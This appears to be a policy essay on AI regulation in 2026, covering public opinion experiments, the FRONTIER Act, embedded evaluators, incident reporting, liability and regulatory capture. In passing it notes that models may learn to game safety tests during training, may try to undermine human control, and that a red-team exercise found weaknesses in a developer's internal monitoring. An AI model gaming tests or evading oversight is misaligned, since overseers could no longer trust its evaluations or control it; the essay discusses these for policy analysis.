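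People's choices depended most on whether a proposal put safety or innovation first. They chose safety-first proposals about 56% of the time and innovation-first proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gaps in favour of government over companies and of international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. Americans also preferred safety and government authority but had no clear preference on international rules.

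Politicians could learn from these preferences which direction to go in, but little about how to design a rule, which fits Leicht's view. But people with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs prioritized safety less strongly than everyone else did, which fits his view less well. If such people negotiate the rules in private, the rules may be somewhat laxer than the public would choose, even without lobbying. The proposals also didn't mention what people would have to give up, so the experiment can't show how much growth or convenience anyone would trade for safety.

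### Would worry about jobs produce rules on catastrophes?

The plan to mobilise people through everyday harms works only if the resulting laws also reduce catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues think public anger over chatbots that encouraged teenagers to kill themselves might lead to compulsory testing, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection, all of which could later apply to more dangerous models. They compare this with environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air, wildlife and energy. But they call the outcome "contingent", because legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots.

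Leicht's worry about capture is that they would stop there, and events in Europe partly support this. The EU quickly banned apps that undress people in photographs while postponing its broader rules for high-risk systems. But American campaigners for children and musicians helped save state laws on catastrophic risk when they defeated the federal moratorium. Campaigns on other AI issues seem to help catastrophic-risk policy more reliably when a coalition is defending existing laws than when it is writing new ones.

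Job loss is the AI issue that mobilises people most, but concern about it may carry over least to safety rules. A legal duty to test chatbots for harm to children could expand to cover help with weapons, but a law that protects jobs would not require anyone to test a model. Support that comes from fear of unemployment could also disappear if job prospects improved, even though a model that could help someone build a weapon would be just as dangerous. In a spring 2024 survey in 11 countries, demand for strict rules on AI at work fell sharply when the scenario included new jobs alongside the losses (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026, *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*).

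Public attention to data centres has a similar problem. In an experiment by Brodeur and co-authors, negative messages about AI's energy use raised support for regulation, but worry about electricity doesn't give people a reason to want safety tests.

There is better evidence on the opposite fear, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its present harms or its benefits, or read no headlines. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation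 or job losses, which stayed higher than concern about catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce this.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the finding as support for a general rule that one worry about AI tends to strengthen another. That may be true of people's feelings, but the experiments did not test whether concern about jobs makes anyone support rules on catastrophes, and they don't settle what happens inside governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, notes that funding and regulators' attention could still shift from one danger to another. For example, a committee with time for only one AI bill would have to choose between chatbots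 and bioweapons even if voters worried about both.

### Would attention divide the parties?

American voters are not yet divided by party over AI. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* cites a poll in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Winsor (2026) reports in *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'* that large majorities of both parties' supporters want tougher rules, and finds it remarkable that neither party has claimed the issue.

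Evidence from other countries is more mixed. Sacchi and Buzzelli found that people on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, although the effect on jobs mattered more than ideology. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, which used a German survey from June 2023, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) also found that political alignment mattered. Lundgren and Tallberg found that ideology made no difference to which designs people preferred. This may be because their proposals did not say who would lose money or work, which is what left and right usually argue about.

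Attention alone doesn't seem to split people. Battiston and colleagues found that the statements they tested had similar effects on people on the left and right, and mostly moved them towards the balanced petition. Data centres are a larger test, because they attracted intense attention in 2026. According to Weigel's *The year tech started losing* (2026), they turned politicians in both parties into sceptics of AI.

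A partisan split would more likely start with party leaders. American Democrats and Republicans held fairly similar views on climate change in the 1990s, then moved far apart as their leaders did. Battiston and colleagues used an invented politician, so their experiment could not detect this effect. The Rutgers surveys of confidence in AI suggest that many voters would follow a cue from their party. They may soon get one, because the president opposes robust regulation and the incoming Democratic majority in Congress appears ready to pass some. A law passed on party lines would also be less likely to last.

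Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* therefore advises people who want AI legislation to pass it soon after the midterms, before the next primaries begin. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations expects AI to be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election (*The Coming AI Backlash*). If that is even partly right, campaigners can only delay the public argument by keeping quiet, so their choice is what to get into law before it starts.

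### From a petition to a vote

About 43% of the people in Battiston and colleagues' experiment said they would sign a petition, and about 3% did. Battiston and colleagues calculate that 3% of the American population would be 6.8 million signatures. But the survey showed every participant a petition, which no campaign can do for a whole country. Only about 340 people signed, so a statement would have had to change the number of signatures by roughly 30% for its effect to be distinguishable from chance. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about people's stated intentions than about their actions.

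Even a real petition signature is weak evidence of how someone will vote. Someone can sign petitions on AI, rents and animal welfare in one evening, but has only one vote for Congress and may never have considered leaving their usual party. Signing may also reflect a passing mood. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants could sign a real petition right after a chatbot had tried to persuade them over two to ten turns of conversation, but an election may come many months after a voter last thought about the subject.

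Suppose 3% of the 300,000 voters in a congressional district signed a petition for AI safety rules, and one signer in 20 cared enough to abandon a representative who opposed the rules. If all 450 of them switched to the challenger, the representative's lead would shrink by 900 votes. That would change the result only in a very close race, but the representative might not know in advance whether the race would be that close.

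Researchers could learn more by asking people to choose between candidates who differ on AI, taxes, abortion and party at once. A study by Borwein and colleagues, which Battiston and colleagues cite, comes closer to this. It found that candidates who promised to protect workers gained less support when the threat was automation or AI than when it was companies moving jobs abroad.

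## Which AI rules could work while the public is not watching?

AI rules are most likely to work without public attention if they give someone other than voters a reason to act when the rules start to fail. Such rules could require evaluators to report to officials, make insurers pay for accidents, or set deadlines that hurt companies if the regulator does nothing. An independent regulator modelled on a central bank looks less promising, mainly because nobody can yet measure the risk it would try to control. A legislature would still have to adopt most of these designs, which may take a moment of public attention.

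### An independent regulator

A regulator of this kind would decide whether companies' safety measures were good enough, and politicians could not easily overrule it or dismiss its leaders. Existing bodies fall well short. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models largely with the developers' cooperation and cannot block a release. The FRONTIER Act would go further, but it was still in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

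Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Commerce Department official would license private evaluators to check the largest developers. The evaluators would have to judge whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Suppose a model is worth $50 billion to its users, and the worst accident would kill 10 million people. If each life counts as $10 million, an evaluator who puts the chance of that accident at 1 in 1,000 expects a loss of $100 billion and should fail the model, while one who puts it at 1 in 10,000 expects a loss of $10 billion and should pass it. At present, nobody could show which evaluator was right. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Good scores on existing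 tests may only mean that the models learned to game them during training. Without an agreed measure, a politician who dislikes the regulator's decisions can call them arbitrary, and a lax regulator is hard to expose.

The new official would not be very independent either, because the Commerce Secretary alone would make the appointment. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill creates the post in one line of its definitions. The bill authorises no budget and no special pay for technical experts, whereas the June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years. The official would still have only 180 days to write several sets of regulations.

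Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out seven tests for when a democracy should hand power to an independent agency in his book *Unelected Power* (2018). Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints them. Tucker doesn't think a need for expertise is enough, because experts can advise politicians who then decide. An AI regulator does worse on these tests than a central bank setting interest rates:

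| Tucker's test | Setting interest rates | Judging AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature can specify the goal | Yes, usually as an inflation target | Only in general words |
| Society has stable preferences about a major cost | Yes | The cost could be enormous, but preferences are still forming |
| Politicians have trouble committing to a policy | Yes | Yes, especially once a company has paid for a model |
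| The tools should work, and outside experts can assess them | Mostly | Outside experts exist, but the tools are unproven |
| The agency makes no big choices about values, distribution or power | Mostly | True of checking safety plans, not of halting AI development |
| The legislature can oversee the agency | Yes | With difficulty, because much of the evidence is secret |
| Prestige can hold officials to the goal | Yes | Possibly |

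The tests suggest giving an AI regulator a narrower job. It could check whether companies follow their published safety plans and report incidents on time, both of which it can measure. Elected politicians would decide how much risk the country should accept. This would make the regulator easier to hold to account, but it might not make AI much safer, because a company could follow a bad plan perfectly.

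Tucker also wants an agency's leaders to have secure jobs and a budget that doesn't need politicians' approval too often. American law now makes job security difficult, since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets presidents fire the heads of independent agencies other than the Federal Reserve.

The decision to stop a model is probably too large for such an agency anyway. The FRONTIER Act would give it to the Commerce Secretary, whose provisional orders would expire after 45 days and final orders after 90 unless there was a new finding of danger, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Anthropic's draft bill would give the decision to a court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks this would make it very hard to block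 a dangerous model. He attributes the choice to the company's experience of a capricious administration. That experience is a fair reason to worry about the FRONTIER Act, because a Commerce Secretary could use the power to punish a company for its politics.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Reporting rules work like fire-alarm oversight. They suit an inattentive public because only a few people have to read the reports. But the law has to define an incident broadly enough. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control over a frontier model as an incident, even if nobody is killed or hurt, which SB 53 requires. The FRONTIER Act might therefore well have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. It would also make large developers report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

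Companies have a reason not to report their own mistakes if they could be punished for them. American aviation partly solved this in the 1970s by letting pilots report near misses to NASA instead of to the agency that punishes them. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. A similar rule for AI could reduce the fine for incidents that a company reports promptly and raise it for those that someone else reveals.

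That threat depends on employees being willing to speak up. The June draft of the House bill would have barred developers from retaliating against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but the official summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no such protection. Paying whistleblowers can help too. The American financial markets regulator gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. At the same rates, a reward under SB 53 would be at most $300,000 per violation, which may not persuade a highly paid engineer to risk a career. The FRONTIER Act's penalty is up to $1 million a day, so if a company hid an incident for 100 days, the reward could reach $30 million.

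### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can find problems that employees miss or keep quiet about, if they have enough access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors.

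In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe narrower access than METR has at Anthropic:

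| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can redact non-public information but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions; what employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside the company |

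All three can say publicly when these limits affected their conclusions, and METR soon had to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

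Anthropic could have vetoed all of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it redacted nothing. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report. Evaluators with deeper access learn more secrets, so companies will probably redact more of their reports, and a public report may be the wrong warning to rely on. The FRONTIER Act would require an evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than nothing but keeps the warning inside the organisation.

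The current arrangements are voluntary, so companies can also narrow or end them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the November agreements but thinks they fall short of that promise. The agreements may be only a first step, since Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

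A law could make access compulsory, but it would also have to settle who chooses and pays the evaluators. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators could also certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators and let the government revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had approved turned out to be dangerous. Daniel King, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this to writing technical standards into law, because good practice will change.

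The best evidence on this question comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo and colleagues. Normally, each industrial plant hired and paid its own auditor, and the auditors often reported pollution just under the legal limit when the real level was higher. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. The changes didn't depend on public attention, but they did require someone to recheck the readings, and smoke readings are far easier to recheck than claims about an AI model's goals.

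### Rules that tighten without a new vote

A legislature can decide in advance that a rule will become stricter on a set date or when something measurable happens. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments work a little like this, because legislatures don't have to approve each one. With AI, the hard part is choosing a trigger that will still make sense in a few years.

The FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its official could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers needed two-thirds less computing each year to produce the same capabilities, then in two years they would need only a ninth as much to match a model that just crosses the threshold today. The law would not cover the new model. A one-way threshold protects small companies from a regulator that keeps expanding its reach, but it also lets coverage shrink unless Congress acts.

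A trigger based on what AI can do would follow the danger more closely, but someone has to judge when a model has reached it. Anthropic set its own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In the public version of its August 2026 report, it wrote that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. This was probably an honest disagreement about uncertain evidence, but a company should not be the judge of whether it has crossed a threshold when crossing it would cost the company billions of dollars.

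Politicians can also switch a trigger off. A 1997 American law tied Medicare's payments for doctors to a formula, which soon required deep cuts. Congress blocked the cuts 17 times between 2003 and 2014, then abolished the formula. But Social Security pensions have risen automatically with prices since 1975, and retired people would notice at once if the increases stopped. Doctors and retired people were both well organised, and the trigger lasted only where it gave them money. An AI rule that tightened automatically would be more like the Medicare formula, since it would burden a few companies that were watching closely.

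American hazardous waste law shows one way to keep regulators from delaying rules when the public is not watching. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to write standards for treating waste before burial, and made burying the waste illegal if the agency missed its deadlines. Lawyers call such a clause a hammer. Companies that would normally have welcomed delay now needed the agency to finish, and it issued the main rules largely on time. A hammer for AI might bar developers from releasing new frontier models if the regulator had not written its testing rules within two years. But companies would fight hard to keep the clause out of the law, and Congress could still remove it later.

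### Making somebody pay for accidents

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, and insurance gives a second company a reason to prevent that harm. In 1866, Connecticut businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which sent engineers to examine the boilers it covered. Its inspectors did not need public support, because the company lost money whenever an insured boiler exploded.

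Liability works much less well when the damage is more than a company can pay. Suppose an AI developer worth $200 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $200 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Insurance doesn't solve this if no insurer can cover the other $800 billion.

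The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed charging companies for the missing part when they cause smaller accidents of the same kind. In this example, the missing part is $800 million a year. If the developer causes a $10 million near miss once every five years, a court would have to add $4 billion in punitive damages each time, 400 times the actual harm. The US Supreme Court has said that such awards should rarely exceed nine times the harm, so courts probably couldn't do this alone.

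Rules that make companies share the losses from an accident could partly replace public scrutiny, as they have in nuclear power. Since 1975, every American reactor operator has been required to contribute to a common fund if any plant has a serious accident, so each has some reason to care how carefully the others work. After the Three Mile Island accident, the operators set up an institute that inspects their plants and privately compares their performance. Frontier AI developers are also few enough to share losses in this way. But they compete directly, unlike the local electricity monopolies that ran the reactors, and they would be reluctant to let rivals inspect their work.

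Insurers may also stop covering AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. An insurer that has excluded a risk has no reason to monitor it. A law could require developers to carry minimum cover and make the government responsible for losses above it, as the Price-Anderson Act did for nuclear reactors. Insurers would then watch for ordinary accidents, but they would have no stake in losses above the policy limit.

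### Who would defend the rules?

Patashnik's research suggests that reforms last when companies have invested in them. SB 53 leads few companies to make such investments. Developers could accept it because complying costs them little, so they would also lose little if it disappeared. The audits in the House proposals would create stronger defenders but are harder to pass. Industry critics had already attacked the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

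Suppose ten developers subject to an audit law each paid evaluators $10 million a year. The evaluators would have $100 million in annual revenue to protect and would probably lobby against repeal. They might fight just as hard for an audit that had stopped finding anything, because they would still be paid for it. Nonprofits such as METR care more about the content of the audits, but they have much less money at stake in any particular law.

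Security firms would gain from rules that make developers protect their models against theft. Their interest matches public safety when the danger is a foreign spy, but not when it is the model's own behaviour. Developers that already comply would want the law to bind their competitors too, as DuPont wanted with limits on CFCs. They would also prefer requirements that are easy for a large company to meet and hard for a small one, whether or not these reduce the danger. Of these groups, insurers have the interest that best matches safety, because a useless rule would cost them money in claims. This applies only to the losses they cover.

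State officials may be the most dependable defenders of AI rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could ask to receive certain reports and could sue developers that broke its reporting and audit rules. They have their own budgets and voters, and many want to run for higher office. They could sue too readily over trivial breaches, but they would not lose interest just because a president did. In exchange, the bill would block new state rules on the same subjects.

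### Capture and consent

Critics of quiet rule-making fear that AI companies will control the people who are supposed to check them. Evaluators depend on companies for access and may hope to work for them. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. An evaluator that might accept such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

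The Gujarat experiment suggests that better rules can greatly reduce this problem. Developers should not choose their evaluators, and evaluators should have to wait before taking jobs with them. OpenAI's protocols already include such waiting periods. The FRONTIER Act would also have Congress's own auditors report every year on whether evaluators remained independent. Sending warnings to more than one authority also helps, because a company would then have to win over a state attorney general as well as a federal official. These measures don't solve the problem that companies know the most about the technology, but leaving AI unregulated would give them more control. The fear of capture is therefore a better reason to write the rules carefully than to have none.

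The objection about consent is that officials would make serious decisions that voters had never considered and could not reverse. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker acknowledges that people "cannot vote out our unelected governors" and that courts cannot make up for this. He argues that a legislature should delegate power to an agency only after wide public debate and with a goal that the public can broadly understand, and should then keep checking both the agency and the law behind it. Politicians could still overrule the agency, but would have to do so openly.

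On this view, voters don't have to follow the regulator's work, but there should be a real public debate before it gets its powers. That rules out a technical compromise that insiders settle before the public notices. It also favours regular reviews, although these are risky if the law expires when legislators neglect to renew it. A safer law would require the legislature to hold a public review every five years but would stay in force unless legislators voted to change it.

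### A reporting rule in its fifth year

Suppose Congress passes a reporting rule in 2027 and gives the office that runs it $100 million a year. By 2032 there has been no serious accident, journalists have turned to other subjects, and the office's budget has fallen to $50 million. If prices have risen by 3% a year and the number of developers has doubled from 10 to 20, the office can spend about $2.2 million on each developer, in 2027 dollars, instead of $10 million. The law hasn't changed, and few voters know about the drop in spending.

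Suppose also that the office has received no incident reports in those five years. This could mean that AI has become safe or that companies have stopped reporting, and a legislator who assumes the first might cut the budget again. Say there is a 50% chance each year of an incident that a company should report. If companies always report, the chance of five years without a report is about 3%. If they report so rarely that the office has only a 10% chance of receiving a report each year, it is 59%. Someone who at first thought these two cases equally likely should now be 95% confident that companies rarely report. This calculation assumes that incidents have not become much rarer, which the office could no longer afford to check.

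Testing the system could reveal more than waiting for an accident. In a similar exercise, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Regular exercises would also give legislators results to review in a year without accidents.

The other designs would weaken at different speeds. Insurers with no claims to pay would probably cut their prices and send fewer inspectors. Evaluators would keep working, because developers pay them, but lax ones would win more business if the office had no staff to review licences. State attorneys general could still sue if somebody told them about a breach. Fees on developers could replace the lost budget, although a hostile director could leave the money unspent, as happened at the consumer bureau. The law could also require any developer that the office had not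 inspected for a year to pause new releases until it was inspected. Developers would then have a reason to ask Congress to restore the budget.
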